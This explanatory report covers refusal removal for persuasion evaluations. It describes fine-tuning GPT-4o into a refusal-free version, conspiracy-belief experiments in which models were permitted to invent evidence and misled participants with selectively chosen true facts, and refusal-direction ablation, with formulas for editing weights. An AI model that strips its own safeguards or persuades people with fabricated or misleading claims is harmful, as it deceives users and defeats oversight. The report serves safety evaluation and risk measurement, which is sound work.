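To fine-tune a model on their own computers, evaluators need a copy of its weights, which companies do not publish for most of their leading models. Some companies have let customers submit training examples through an online interface and then use the resulting fine-tuned model remotely. Researchers have made refusal-free versions of GPT-4o in this way and tested how often they try to persuade. They have also tested how much such a model changes beliefs in conversations with more than a thousand people.

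### What the customer controls

The customer uploads a file of requests paired with answers. The provider trains the model on them, then lets the customer send requests to the new version and read its replies. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* documentation lists commands to create, pause, resume or cancel a training job, check its status and read a log of events.

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model through a provider's interface can compare its replies before and after, but cannot see its weights or tell what changed inside it. Finding the model's refusal direction, or testing whether it still represents a request as harmful, requires access to its activations, which the evaluator does not have.

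The provider also decides which models customers may train, by which methods and on what data. Kowal and colleagues note that OpenAI runs a classifier on training data to block explicitly harmful examples. Researchers have still removed nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals through the interface.

The provider's terms of use also apply. They may allow fine-tuning for ordinary business but not for removing a model's refusals, so an evaluator would be wise to get the provider's agreement first. Kowal and colleagues shared an early version of their results with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Afterwards, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted far less persuasion on plainly harmful topics.

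That improved safety, but it also shows that measurement is difficult when a provider can change a hosted model between two tests. The model can even change during a test. Google upgraded the service from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro while Costello and colleagues were collecting data on it.

### Which models outsiders can still train

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026. On July 2, the company stopped accepting new training jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

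Those customers have few models to choose from. One developer wrote in the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only o4-mini and versions of GPT-4.1 could still be fine-tuned. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and the smallest version of GPT-4.1, which leaves GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Both date from April 2025, so even an evaluator with access can't use the service to study a current OpenAI model.

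OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and the remaining GPT-4.1 models on January 14, 2027, along with every version that customers have fine-tuned from them, so existing refusal-free versions will disappear too. The shutdown includes the exact version of GPT-4o that Costello and colleagues used as their standard model. Unless OpenAI sells continued access, as it sometimes does for retired models, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the comparison described below. An evaluator working with published weights can keep both the standard and refusal-free versions indefinitely.

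Cloud companies also offer remote fine-tuning of some open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-20b. This saves an evaluator the cost of hardware, but it does not extend the method to models whose weights are secret.

### GPT-4o's attempt rate before and after

Kowal and colleagues ran APE, their test of how often models try to persuade, on GPT-4o before and after refusal removal. The table shows how often the model attempted persuasion or refused in its first reply, in conversations about five kinds of plainly harmful act. Where the two rates add up to less than 100%, the model neither argued for the act nor refused in most of the remaining replies.

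| Kind of harm | Attempts: original | Attempts: modified | Refusals: original | Refusals: modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical violence | 83% | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| Human trafficking | 67% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Mass murder | 48% | 93% | 38% | 2% |
| Sexual assault | 54% | 99% | 39% | 0% |
| Torture | 91% | 100% | 9% | 0% |

Refusals fell from 9–39% to 0–2%. On harmless topics, where the original model already complied, fine-tuning made almost no difference.

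Evasive replies also became rarer. On mass murder, the original model avoided the argument without refusing in 14% of conversations, and the modified model did so in 5%. The modified model argued for the act in 93% of conversations, and evasions account for most of the rest. An evaluator who counted only refusals would put its compliance at 98%.

If refusals and evasions have no effect on belief, and the modified model argues as well as the original, its measured effect should be almost twice the original's on mass murder and a tenth larger on torture. Nobody can ethically test this on people. The high attempt rates may also depend partly on the choice of statements. Kowal and colleagues used a refusal-free model to write the harmful statements in APE because ordinary models often decline to. Such a model may be especially ready to argue for the kind of statements it writes.

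The second assumption, that the modified model argues as well as the original, is more doubtful. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate everything about the training answers, including their style and quality. Kowal and colleagues warn that the result could be a model that is "willing to attempt persuasion on anything but has greatly diminished ...". They consider this most likely when the training answers are worse than the original model's own would have been, for example because a much weaker model wrote them. APE can't detect this problem because it doesn't grade the strength of arguments.

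### The conspiracy experiments

Costello and colleagues tested a refusal-free GPT-4o on people. FAR.AI, a research organisation that also led the work on APE, had fine-tuned it to refuse as little as possible while keeping its abilities. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. The first three, with 2,724 participants, used GPT-4o:

- Study 1 used the refusal-free version.
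- Study 2 used the standard version.
- Study 3 used the standard version with an instruction to argue truthfully.

Study 4 used four newer models with their normal safeguards.

Participants first described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for believing and doubting it. A language model checked that the description expressed real uncertainty, and people who failed the check could try once more. Participants then rated how likely the theory was to be true, and only those who answered near the middle of the scale continued. Popular subjects included the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the Moon landings and the attacks of September 11. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

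The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a model that argued either for the theory (promoting) or against it (debunking). The participant's description was the first message. Participants could leave after two messages and had to stop after ten, though most sent about four or five. They then rated the theory again.

In Studies 1 and 2, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence whichever side it argued. Any difference in how often the two versions of GPT-4o made things up therefore came from the models or the participants, not from the instructions.

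Half the participants heard arguments for a theory that was probably false, so the researchers debriefed them before they left. These participants first read that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a new instance of standard GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it.

The corrections lowered belief, at least immediately. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points during the debriefing and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below where it had started. One participant in Study 2 rated a theory about chemtrails at 49 before the conversation. The rating rose to 99 after GPT-4o argued for the theory and dropped to 10 after the debriefing.

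### Beliefs changed by similar amounts

The table shows the main results for GPT-4o. A language model with web access rated the accuracy of each factual claim from 0 to 100, and claims rated below 40 count as false.

| | Study 1: refusal-free | Study 2: standard | Study 3: standard, truth-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Attempt rate, promoting | 97% | 97% | 85.2% |
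| Attempt rate, debunking | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Change in belief, promoting | +13.6 | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief, debunking | −12.1 | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| Accuracy of claims, promoting | 65.0 | 67.5 | 85.6 |
| Accuracy of claims, debunking | 77.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 |
| False claims, promoting | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims, debunking | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The refusal-free model raised belief by 13.6 points and the standard model by 11.9. The standard model had almost no refusals to remove, since it argued for the theories in 97% of conversations, just as often as the refusal-free model. The 1.7-point difference is therefore weak evidence that removing refusals uncovered hidden skill.

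The comparison therefore can't show whether removing refusals recovers hidden skill, but it can still test whether fine-tuning distorts a model's persuasiveness. If fine-tuning had changed only GPT-4o's refusals, the two versions should have had the same effect on belief. If it had made the model willing to persuade but less able to, as Kowal and colleagues warned it could, the refusal-free version should have done clearly worse.

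The refusal-free model was not clearly worse than the standard model at either promoting or debunking. Its effect was 1.74 points larger when promoting (95% confidence interval from 0.4 points smaller to 3.9 points larger) and 0.73 points smaller when debunking (from 3.7 points smaller to 2.2 points larger).

These intervals rule out a large loss of skill more firmly for promoting than for debunking. Relative to the standard model's effects, they range from a loss of about 3% to a gain of about 33% for promoting, and from a loss of about 29% to a gain of about 17% for debunking. Promoting matters most to a risk assessor, and the evidence against serious damage there is fairly good. The evidence that the two versions are equally persuasive is much weaker. Costello and colleagues describe the debunking effects in the first three studies as statistically equivalent because no difference was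 significant, but the data establish equivalence between these two models only if a difference of 3.7 points is small enough to ignore.

### Different people talked to each model

The confidence intervals account only for chance variation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to promoting or debunking, but recruited separate samples for the two models. If those samples differed in how easily people changed their minds, the models' scores would differ even if the models were identical.

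The samples looked alike in most recorded respects. Their average ages were 59.1 and 58.9, and 55% and 53% were women. Other characteristics were more closely related to persuasion. Across all four studies, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to persuade. The gap in belief change between promoting and debunking also depended on the theory. It was about 39 points for the theory that September 11 was an inside job, but only 18 for theories about Area 51, a secret American air base. A small difference in which theories people chose could therefore produce a difference of a point or two between studies.

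Comparing the promoting and debunking groups within each study avoids part of this problem, since both groups came from the same sample. Promoting moved belief 1.5 points more than debunking did in Study 1, and 1.0 point less in Study 2. Removing refusals therefore appears to have favoured promoting over debunking by about 2.5 points. Combining the uncertainty of the two studies gives an approximate interval from −1.1 to 6.1, so this shift could easily be due to chance. The calculation removes differences between the samples that affect both groups equally, such as general openness to persuasion, but not those that affect only one group.

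A stronger experiment would randomly assign people to the refusal-free or the standard model within a single study. Costello and colleagues had no particular reason to do this, because they were studying whether AI persuades people of falsehoods as easily as of the truth. They decided to compare the two models only after they had collected the data.

The attempt rates are also uncertain because they depend only on the first substantive reply. A model that began by arguing for the theory and later backed away would still count as complying. If the standard model did this more often, it may have held back some skill, which the 97% figure would not show.

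### The modified model was briefer and less accurate

The two versions changed beliefs by similar amounts, but the refusal-free model argued more briefly, writing about 820 words per conversation compared with about 1,250 for the standard model. Participants wrote about 120 words in both studies, so the difference did not come from people saying less.

The refusal-free model's shorter replies contained about as many facts as the standard model's. Costello and colleagues counted the specific, checkable claims that bore on the participant's theory and found an average of 12.9 per conversation in Study 1 and 12.6 in Study 2. That is about 1.6 claims per hundred words for the refusal-free model and 1.0 for the standard one. Other research suggests that language models persuade mainly by presenting a lot of relevant information. If so, the refusal-free model may have lost little persuasiveness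 by being brief, because it kept the facts.

Accuracy differed most when the models argued for the truth. In debunking conversations, the refusal-free model's claims scored 77.2 for accuracy, compared with 87.0 for the standard model, and 11.8% of its claims were false, compared with 4.5%. When the models were promoting instead, both were inaccurate, and their accuracy scores differed by only 2.5 points.

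This has at least two possible explanations. The standard model had permission to invent evidence but rarely needed to when the facts supported its argument. Fine-tuning may have weakened a habit of accuracy, so that the modified model invented evidence more often. Or it may have damaged the model's recall of facts, causing more unintentional errors. The accuracy scores don't show which false claims were invented and which were mistakes. They also come from an automated fact-checker and two separate samples, though differences in which theories people picked are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly ten points.

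Either explanation is a reason for caution about the similar effects on belief. The model could have become a worse writer but also more willing to say whatever would convince people, with the two side effects cancelling out. The size of the accuracy gap in promoting conversations suggests that any gain from this willingness was small. False claims were also not essential to persuasion. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2.

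### Telling the standard model to be truthful

Study 3 kept standard GPT-4o's weights and changed its instructions. The researchers withdrew the permission to invent evidence and told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking remained almost as effective, but the effect of promoting fell from 11.9 points to 4.55.

Part of this drop came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory and belief fell. Belief rose by about 7.8 points when the model complied, as calculated earlier.

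Costello and colleagues report that compliant conversations in Study 3 kept 64% of the effect of the standard model and 57% of the effect of the refusal-free one. Applying these percentages to the overall effects of 11.9 and 13.6 points gives 7.6 and 7.8 points, so the calculation agrees well with their analysis.

More than half of the 7.35-point drop in the effectiveness of promoting seems to come from weaker persuasion in conversations where the model did try, although the researchers attribute the drop largely to non-compliance. If the model had complied every time, with an effect of 7.8 points, promoting would still have lost about 4 points. The estimate is approximate because the theories that the model agreed to promote truthfully may have been easier to defend than the rest.

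When it complied, the model misled people mostly with true statements. It could emphasise suggestive facts or leave out the context that would explain them. Only 5.9% of its claims were false, yet people's belief in theories that were overwhelmingly false rose. A safeguard that checks individual claims would miss much of this.

The instructions mattered much more than the fine-tuning, which is important for risk assessment. The same weights produced effects of 11.9 and 4.55 points under two different sets of instructions, while the refusal-free and standard versions differed by less than 2 points under the same instructions.

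Study 3 has some weaknesses that the first two studies lack. The researchers did not preregister it separately (file its own analysis plan in advance), although they kept the plan from Study 2. Its participants were also about eleven years younger on average. However, age was not reliably related to persuasion in the combined data, and the drop is too large for modest differences between samples to explain.

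### Newer models with their normal safeguards

In Study 4, Costello and colleagues tested four newer models without removing any refusals. The instructions again allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Attempt rate, promoting | Change in belief, promoting | Change in belief, debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | −25.3 |
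| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | −14.0 | not listed |

Three of the four newer models raised belief by more than the refusal-free GPT-4o had, even with all their safeguards in place. The comparison is rough because the samples differed and the newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation. Still, removing refusals from an old model doesn't give an upper bound on how persuasive newer ones can be.

Study 4 also shows how the treatment of refusals can change a headline result. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. In conversations where the model complied, debunking affected what people would post roughly three times as much as promoting did. Across all conversations, the ratio was 28, because the models' failures to promote the theories cancelled out most of the effect of promoting. Someone estimating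 the danger from a refusal-free model should use the smaller ratio.

GPT-5.2 is the only model in these experiments that held back often enough for refusal removal to reveal much. When asked to promote a theory, it explicitly refused in only 15.6% of conversations and argued against the theory in another 62.5%. Fine-tuning that stopped the explicit refusals could therefore leave most of its resistance in place, so an evaluator would have to check that the fine-tuned model argued for the theory.

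A version of GPT-5.2 without refusals would test whether suppressed persuasion skill can be recovered, which GPT-4o could not do. If GPT-5.2's skill was intact, this version should raise belief about as much as other leading models do, instead of lowering it by 14 points. But OpenAI did not let customers fine-tune GPT-5.2, so only OpenAI, or someone it gives special access, could run that experiment.

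## Removing the refusal direction from a model's activations

Refusal-direction ablation, or abliteration, lets evaluators who have a model's weights remove its refusals without training it on any examples. It usually stops most refusals of harmful requests, but a model can also give evasive or weakened responses to persuasion tasks, and these may not depend on the deleted direction.

### Activations and directions

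As a language model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each word. Each layer of the model computes something from the list and adds the result back, so the list is a running total of the layers' contributions. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, the list has 3,584 numbers.

A list of numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow. Two numbers describe an arrow on a sheet of paper, and 3,584 numbers describe one in a space with 3,584 dimensions, where the arithmetic is the same. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern across many of the numbers, and it sometimes has a clear meaning even though a single number rarely does.

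The dot product *r*·*x* measures how much of a direction *r* an activation *x* contains. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If *r* has length 1, the dot product is the length of the part of *x* that lies along *r*. The dot product of two directions of length 1 is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

### Finding and deleting the direction

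Arditi and colleagues published the basic finding in 2024, after experiments on 13 chat models that Young (2026) summarises in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* They averaged a model's activations on harmful requests, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted one average from the other:

*d* = average *x* on harmful requests − average *x* on harmless requests

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to individual requests and keeps what distinguishes the two groups. Dividing *d* by its length gives the refusal direction *r*, which has length 1.

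The researchers then tested whether *r* affects the model's behavior. Adding a multiple of *r* to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, and removing *r* made them answer harmful ones. Both tests are necessary because a direction could accompany refusals without causing them.

The formula for removal is:

*x*′ = *x* − (*r*·*x*)*r*

Ablation subtracts from an activation *x* its component along the refusal direction *r*, a unit vector, giving *x*′ = *x* − (*r*·*x*)*r*. The result has no component along *r*, since *r*·*x*′ = *r*·*x* − (*r*·*x*)(*r*·*r*), which is 0 because *r*·*r* = 1.

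An evaluator can apply this formula throughout the model while it runs, or change the weights once so that no layer ever adds anything along *r*. For each matrix W whose output goes into the running total, the new matrix is:

W′ = W − *r*(*r*ᵀW)

Here *r*ᵀ is *r* written as a row. The output of W′ never has a component along *r*, so a sum of such outputs has none either. Changing the weights is mathematically equivalent to changing the activations, as Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) note in *Base LLMs refuse too*. An evaluator can switch the change to the activations off again, while changing the weights produces a model that anyone can run normally.

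The direction *r* may represent more than refusal, because harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in subject and tone, and the subtraction captures every average difference. Harmfulness itself, the most obvious candidate, seems to be represented largely separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, pushing activations along a harmfulness direction could make a model interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgment of harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS. A model without its refusal direction therefore probably still represents a harmful request as harmful, as fine-tuned models often do.

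### A worked example

Suppose that a model's activations had only two numbers, with *r* = (0.6, 0.8) and *x* = (10, 0). The dot product is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 6, so removal subtracts 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8) and leaves:

*x*′ = (6.4, −4.8)

The refusal component is now zero, because 0.6 × 6.4 + 0.8 × (−4.8) = 0. But removing it changed the second number from 0 to −4.8. If that number also affected how formal the model's replies are, their formality would change.

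The size of such a change depends on the angle between the two directions. For any other direction *v* of length 1, removal changes the amount of *v* in the activation by −(*r*·*x*)(*r*·*v*), the refusal component times the cosine similarity, with the sign reversed. In the example, the second number has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with *r*, so removal lowers it by 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. With a similarity of 0.16, as between harm and refusal in GPT-OSS, the change would be just under 1.

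Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so removing the refusal direction should barely affect most unrelated features. Features that a model learned together with refusing may overlap more with that direction. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports unintended shifts in some models' optimism and confidence on a task with nothing to refuse.

Removing one direction can alter the effect of another even when the two are perpendicular, as Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. The formula describes the immediate change in the activations, but later layers combine directions in more complicated ways.

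### One direction or several

Ablation assumes that refusal lies along a single direction, separate from the rest of what the model does. Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the idea of a single direction by finding several that worked independently of one another. They found these by searching directly rather than by subtracting average activations. Each direction had to cause refusals when added and stop them when removed, while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged.

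They also found whole regions of working directions, which they call cones. A cone consists of every combination λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … in which the *b*'s are perpendicular directions and the λ's are nonnegative and not all zero. Every direction in the cone controls refusal, and the largest cones had five dimensions. The difference between averages is therefore one of many usable directions, and it may not be the least disruptive, since directions from the researchers' search did less damage to performance on a test of truthfulness.

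Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some concerned safety, such as refusals to help with crime, and others concerned requests that were ambiguous or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, and the refusals differed mainly in wording. For example, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that it is not human.

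Removing the directions gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues tested the removal of each direction on a mixed pool of requests that the models had refused. In 27 of the 33 combinations of direction and model, it stopped fewer than a quarter of the refusals. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 kinds stopped 70% to 87% of them, depending on the model.

Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety topics, while models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of other kinds of requests. This is hard to reconcile with the mixed-pool results, where removing the main safety direction stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals. Still, both results suggest that removing a direction derived from one kind of refusal may leave another kind in place.

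In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) removed between one and five directions at a time from two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Removing one direction was enough to stop the models from refusing harmful requests, and removing more added little. Different ways of calculating the direction gave distinct results that worked about equally well. But when an instruction told the models to refuse everything, removing even five directions did not reliably stop them. The larger model kept refusing, and the smaller one's replies often became incoherent.

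These findings conflict less than they appear to, because one direction can be enough to control safety refusals even if other directions can control them too. Perhaps a model refuses only when the combined strength of several signals is high enough, so deleting any one of them prevents the refusal. Or different kinds of refusal may have partly separate triggers, so deleting one trigger leaves the others working.

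### Refusals on political topics

Politics is a common subject of persuasion tests, and some models handle it separately from other sensitive topics. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) tested open-weight models on subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In four of the five models compared, the direction for politically sensitive questions was almost perpendicular to the direction for harmful requests. After the harmful-request direction was removed, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B still refused 35% of the political questions and evaded another 23%.

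Removing the political direction from Qwen3-8B ended its refusals but damaged its knowledge. It described the wrong event in 39% of its replies, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and gave the wrong date in another 20%. Only 1% of replies were accurate. This resembles the toy example, where the second number changed because it overlapped with *r*. Such damage would be a serious side effect when studying persuasion, since models seem to persuade largely by presenting relevant facts.

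Removing the political direction caused no such mix-ups in three other models, where the share of accurate replies rose slightly, from 47% to 53%. Frank's procedure may also have worsened the damage in Qwen3-8B, because it subtracted at least twice the component along the political direction, which reverses the component instead of deleting it. In the toy example, subtracting twice the component would give (2.8, −9.6), with −6 along *r* instead of 0.

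Estimates of a direction can be wrong when the sample is small. With eight pairs of harmful and harmless requests, Frank calculated a cosine similarity of 0.83 between the political and safety directions in one model. With a larger sample, the similarity was 0.06. An evaluator who relied on the first figure would have expected removing one direction to eliminate both kinds of refusal.

### Refusal directions in base models

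Refusal does not come entirely from safety training. Kissane and colleagues found that three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase, and base models are sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so the exact rate matters less than the finding that these models often refused.

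In two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the refusal direction already affected refusals before any chat training. Adding it raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, and removing it almost eliminated refusals. Later training seems to have strengthened a mechanism these models had learned from ordinary text.

The training text of the first two models may have included ChatGPT conversations, since ChatGPT had been public for some time when they were trained. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text collected before ChatGPT's release. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, but removing the refusal direction did not stop the refusals. These were often short, blunt or confused, and sometimes consisted of a statement that it did not understand. LLaMA 1 7B was also a weaker model overall, which could explain the difference equally well.

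An evaluator therefore can't assume that a base model is a refusal-free version of the chat model. The base model may need ablation too, and ablation may fail on it.

### How many refusals remain

Removing the direction often leaves few refusals of direct harmful requests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives results on 487 requests for four models that reason before they answer. The ranges below cover two ways of deriving the direction.

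| Model | Refusals before ablation | Refusals after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93% | 3.5–7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | about 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39% | 0.4–10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | about 4% |

These figures count any reply that gave little useful help, including unfinished ones, so they probably overstate how often the models still declined.

The results do not carry over to every model. In November 2026, Young compared newer and older releases of several open model families and found that the amount of refusal left after removing the direction varied by family. Newer models were not consistently harder to change. Evaluators therefore need to measure the remaining refusal in each model they test.

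### Ablation compared with fine-tuning

Ablation needs access to the model's weights or activations, which a provider's fine-tuning interface does not give. It also changes the model less than fine-tuning does. The correction *r*(*r*ᵀW) alters a matrix's output in only one direction, so it is a rank-one update, the smallest possible, and evaluators calculate it instead of training it.

Ablation gives the model no training answers to imitate. This may explain why ablation hardly affected answer quality in the Safety Gap Toolkit's tests, while fine-tuning usually lowered it. Ablation also cannot teach the model to argue better, so any increase in the model's persuasive effect is more likely to reflect skill it already had.

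Ablation's lack of training examples is also a weakness. Fine-tuning makes a compliant answer more likely, whereas ablation only removes one influence towards refusing, and the rest of the model's training determines what it does instead. If the model still refuses some requests after fine-tuning, evaluators can train it on more examples of that kind. If it still refuses after ablation, they can delete more directions, but each deletion risks disturbing something else, as the incoherent replies in Wang and colleagues' experiments illustrate.

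### Deflection, hedging and drift

None of these experiments measured persuasion. Their relevance depends on whether a model that holds back from persuading uses the same mechanism as one that refuses to help with a crime. One reason to doubt this is that GPT-4o argued in favour of many harmful acts that it refused to help with.

Suppressing refusals can also produce deflections instead of compliance. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied how Gemma-2-9B responds to questions about itself, such as requests to reveal its hidden instructions. They switched off internal features associated with refusing these questions, a method related to ablation. A count of typical refusal phrases fell from 100% of replies to 35%, which looks like a large gain in compliance. A second language model, which judged the replies by their content, gave a different picture:

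| Type of reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 65% | 40% |
| Deflection | 35% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 10% |

Refusals fell by 25 percentage points, but 15 of those points became deflections. The test used at most 20 questions of this kind, so the proportions are rough, but the discrepancy between the two counts is too large to ignore. In a persuasion test, a deflection does not raise the attempt rate.

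The same experiments suggest that refusal directions affect how a model refuses as well as whether it does. When Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests while the model was declining questions about itself, it still declined, but its use of words about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per hundred tokens. Removing a direction might likewise change a model's tone without making it argue for its assigned position.

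Deflection is common on political subjects even in unmodified models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) classifies 23% of political answers in Chinese as deflections or heavily qualified help, compared with 2% in English. Frank found that Qwen3-8B refused four of 16 political questions in Chinese, while the newer Qwen3.5 models refused none and answered with government talking points instead. Ablation would appear unnecessary for the newer models because they have no refusals to remove, but they might still be reluctant to argue against the government's position.

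Hedging seems to have its own direction. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations on factual questions they answered confidently with those on questions they answered with phrases like "I'm not sure, but". Adding the difference between the two averages to the activations increased hedging, and subtracting it reduced hedging, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

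If this direction is perpendicular to *r*, a model with *r* deleted may agree to argue but still hedge. But the two directions may overlap. When Ji and colleagues used the hedging direction to make a Llama model express more uncertainty where its answers were unreliable, the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 19% to 28%. Those were admissions of ignorance rather than safety refusals, and the questions called for short factual answers, so the result provides little evidence about how much a model hedges in a political argument.

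One reader of Kissane and colleagues' post, who tests models for dangerous abilities, described a similar problem. In this reader's experience, when a clever prompt gets a model to answer an extreme request it would otherwise refuse, the answer is usually weaker than a fine-tuned model's. The reader had no data to share and had not tried ablation enough to know whether it also leads to weaker answers.

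Drift may have even less to do with *r*, since it also occurs on harmless topics, where the refusal direction is presumably inactive.

This can greatly affect a measurement. Suppose an open-weight model behaved as GPT-5.2 did with conspiracy theories, complying in 21.4% of conversations, refusing outright in 15.6% and arguing the other side in most of the rest. If ablation turned every outright refusal into an attempt but did not change the counterarguments, the model would still attempt persuasion in only 37% of conversations.

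## Side effects on how a model argues

Removing refusals can change both how often a model tries to persuade and how well it argues. In the equation for the measured effect, evaluators want removal to raise the attempt rate *a* without changing *e1*, the average effect when the model tries. But *e1* depends on how confident the model sounds, how accurate its facts are, how warmly it treats the listener, whether it keeps to its assigned side and whether it follows instructions about strategy. Researchers have measured all of these in modified models, but mostly outside persuasion experiments, so evaluators usually have to infer how changes in them affect a persuasion score.

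### General abilities after ablation

Ablation usually changes a model's general abilities only slightly. Young tested 42 ablated versions of ten open-weight models on knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming. Their average scores across five tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports general knowledge test scores for six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Ablation changed five of the scores by less than one point, about as much as deleting a random direction did, and lowered the sixth by 2.1 points.

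Young's versions still refused 31.5% of harmful requests on average, so their abilities may have survived partly because the changes were mild. But removing more refusals need not weaken a model's abilities much. Eight ablated versions published by others refused only 6.4% of the same requests. For two newer models, these versions refused far less than Young's did, and their abilities still changed little.

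Some models fare much worse. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) reports that one ablation tool lowered a 9-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics by 18.8 points, to 52%. The same model scored 72% with another tool. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that ablated reasoning models generally did worse on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and other hard problems.

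The usual check for damage from ablation can miss a loss of ability. It measures how far the model's predictions for the first word of its reply have moved from the original model's. In Young's tests, this measure was unrelated to the loss of ability (rank correlation −0.03), while a measure covering whole answers tracked it (−0.48). The second measure is especially useful for studying persuasion, since an argument can run to hundreds of words.

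### Confidence and doubt

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Aleksander Fafuła, July 2026) tested whether ablation changes a model's judgments and the confidence it expresses in them. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read analysts' briefs and a debate about a company on the Warsaw stock exchange, then bet on whether the share price would rise or fall. It also rated its confidence from 0 to 1 and wrote one sentence criticising its own decision. The original and ablated versions of a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model each judged 60 stocks over 18 weeks, with five runs per stock per week, for a total of 21,600 decisions.

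No model refused any of the requests, so ablation had no refusals to remove. Any difference between the original and ablated versions is therefore a side effect.

| Change after ablation | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Concessions per 100 words of self-criticism | +1.39 | +1.00 |
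| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |

Concessions here are words like "although" and "despite". The rise in optimism is the best-supported result, because Fafuła predicted it in a plan filed before the experiment and it appeared in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell. The word counts are more tentative, because Fafuła settled on the word list only after collecting the data.

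Optimism could bias a persuasion score in either direction, depending on which side the model argues. An optimistic model may argue more forcefully for an investment or a new policy, and less forcefully when warning about one. Using fewer uncertainty words would probably make an argument sound firmer. The extra concessions could weaken the argument or make the model seem fair-minded.

Stated confidence barely changed in Gemma but rose substantially in Qwen, so an evaluator can't know how it will change in a given model without measuring it. Stated confidence also may not show how firmly a model holds a position. The ablated Gemma rated itself slightly less confident than the original, but it chose the same side about as consistently when given the same decision several times.

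The main limitation is that the models bet on stocks, so the experiment didn't test whether their reasoning could change a reader's mind. All the decisions used one role and one language, Polish. Both ablated models came from the same maker, huihui-ai, which has not fully published its procedure. According to *What does abliteration actually cost*, the maker describes its method for another model as "a crude, proof-of-concept implementation". More careful ablation might have smaller side effects.

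### Faulty copies of modified models

Fafuła also found a fault in the ablated Gemma's chat template that could ruin a persuasion test. A chat template is a small file that arranges the instructions and the user's messages in the format the model expects. The ablated Gemma's template was outdated. It wrapped the instructions in stray brackets and replaced line breaks with code. Fafuła discarded the results, switched to the original model's template and collected all 5,400 of the ablated model's decisions again.

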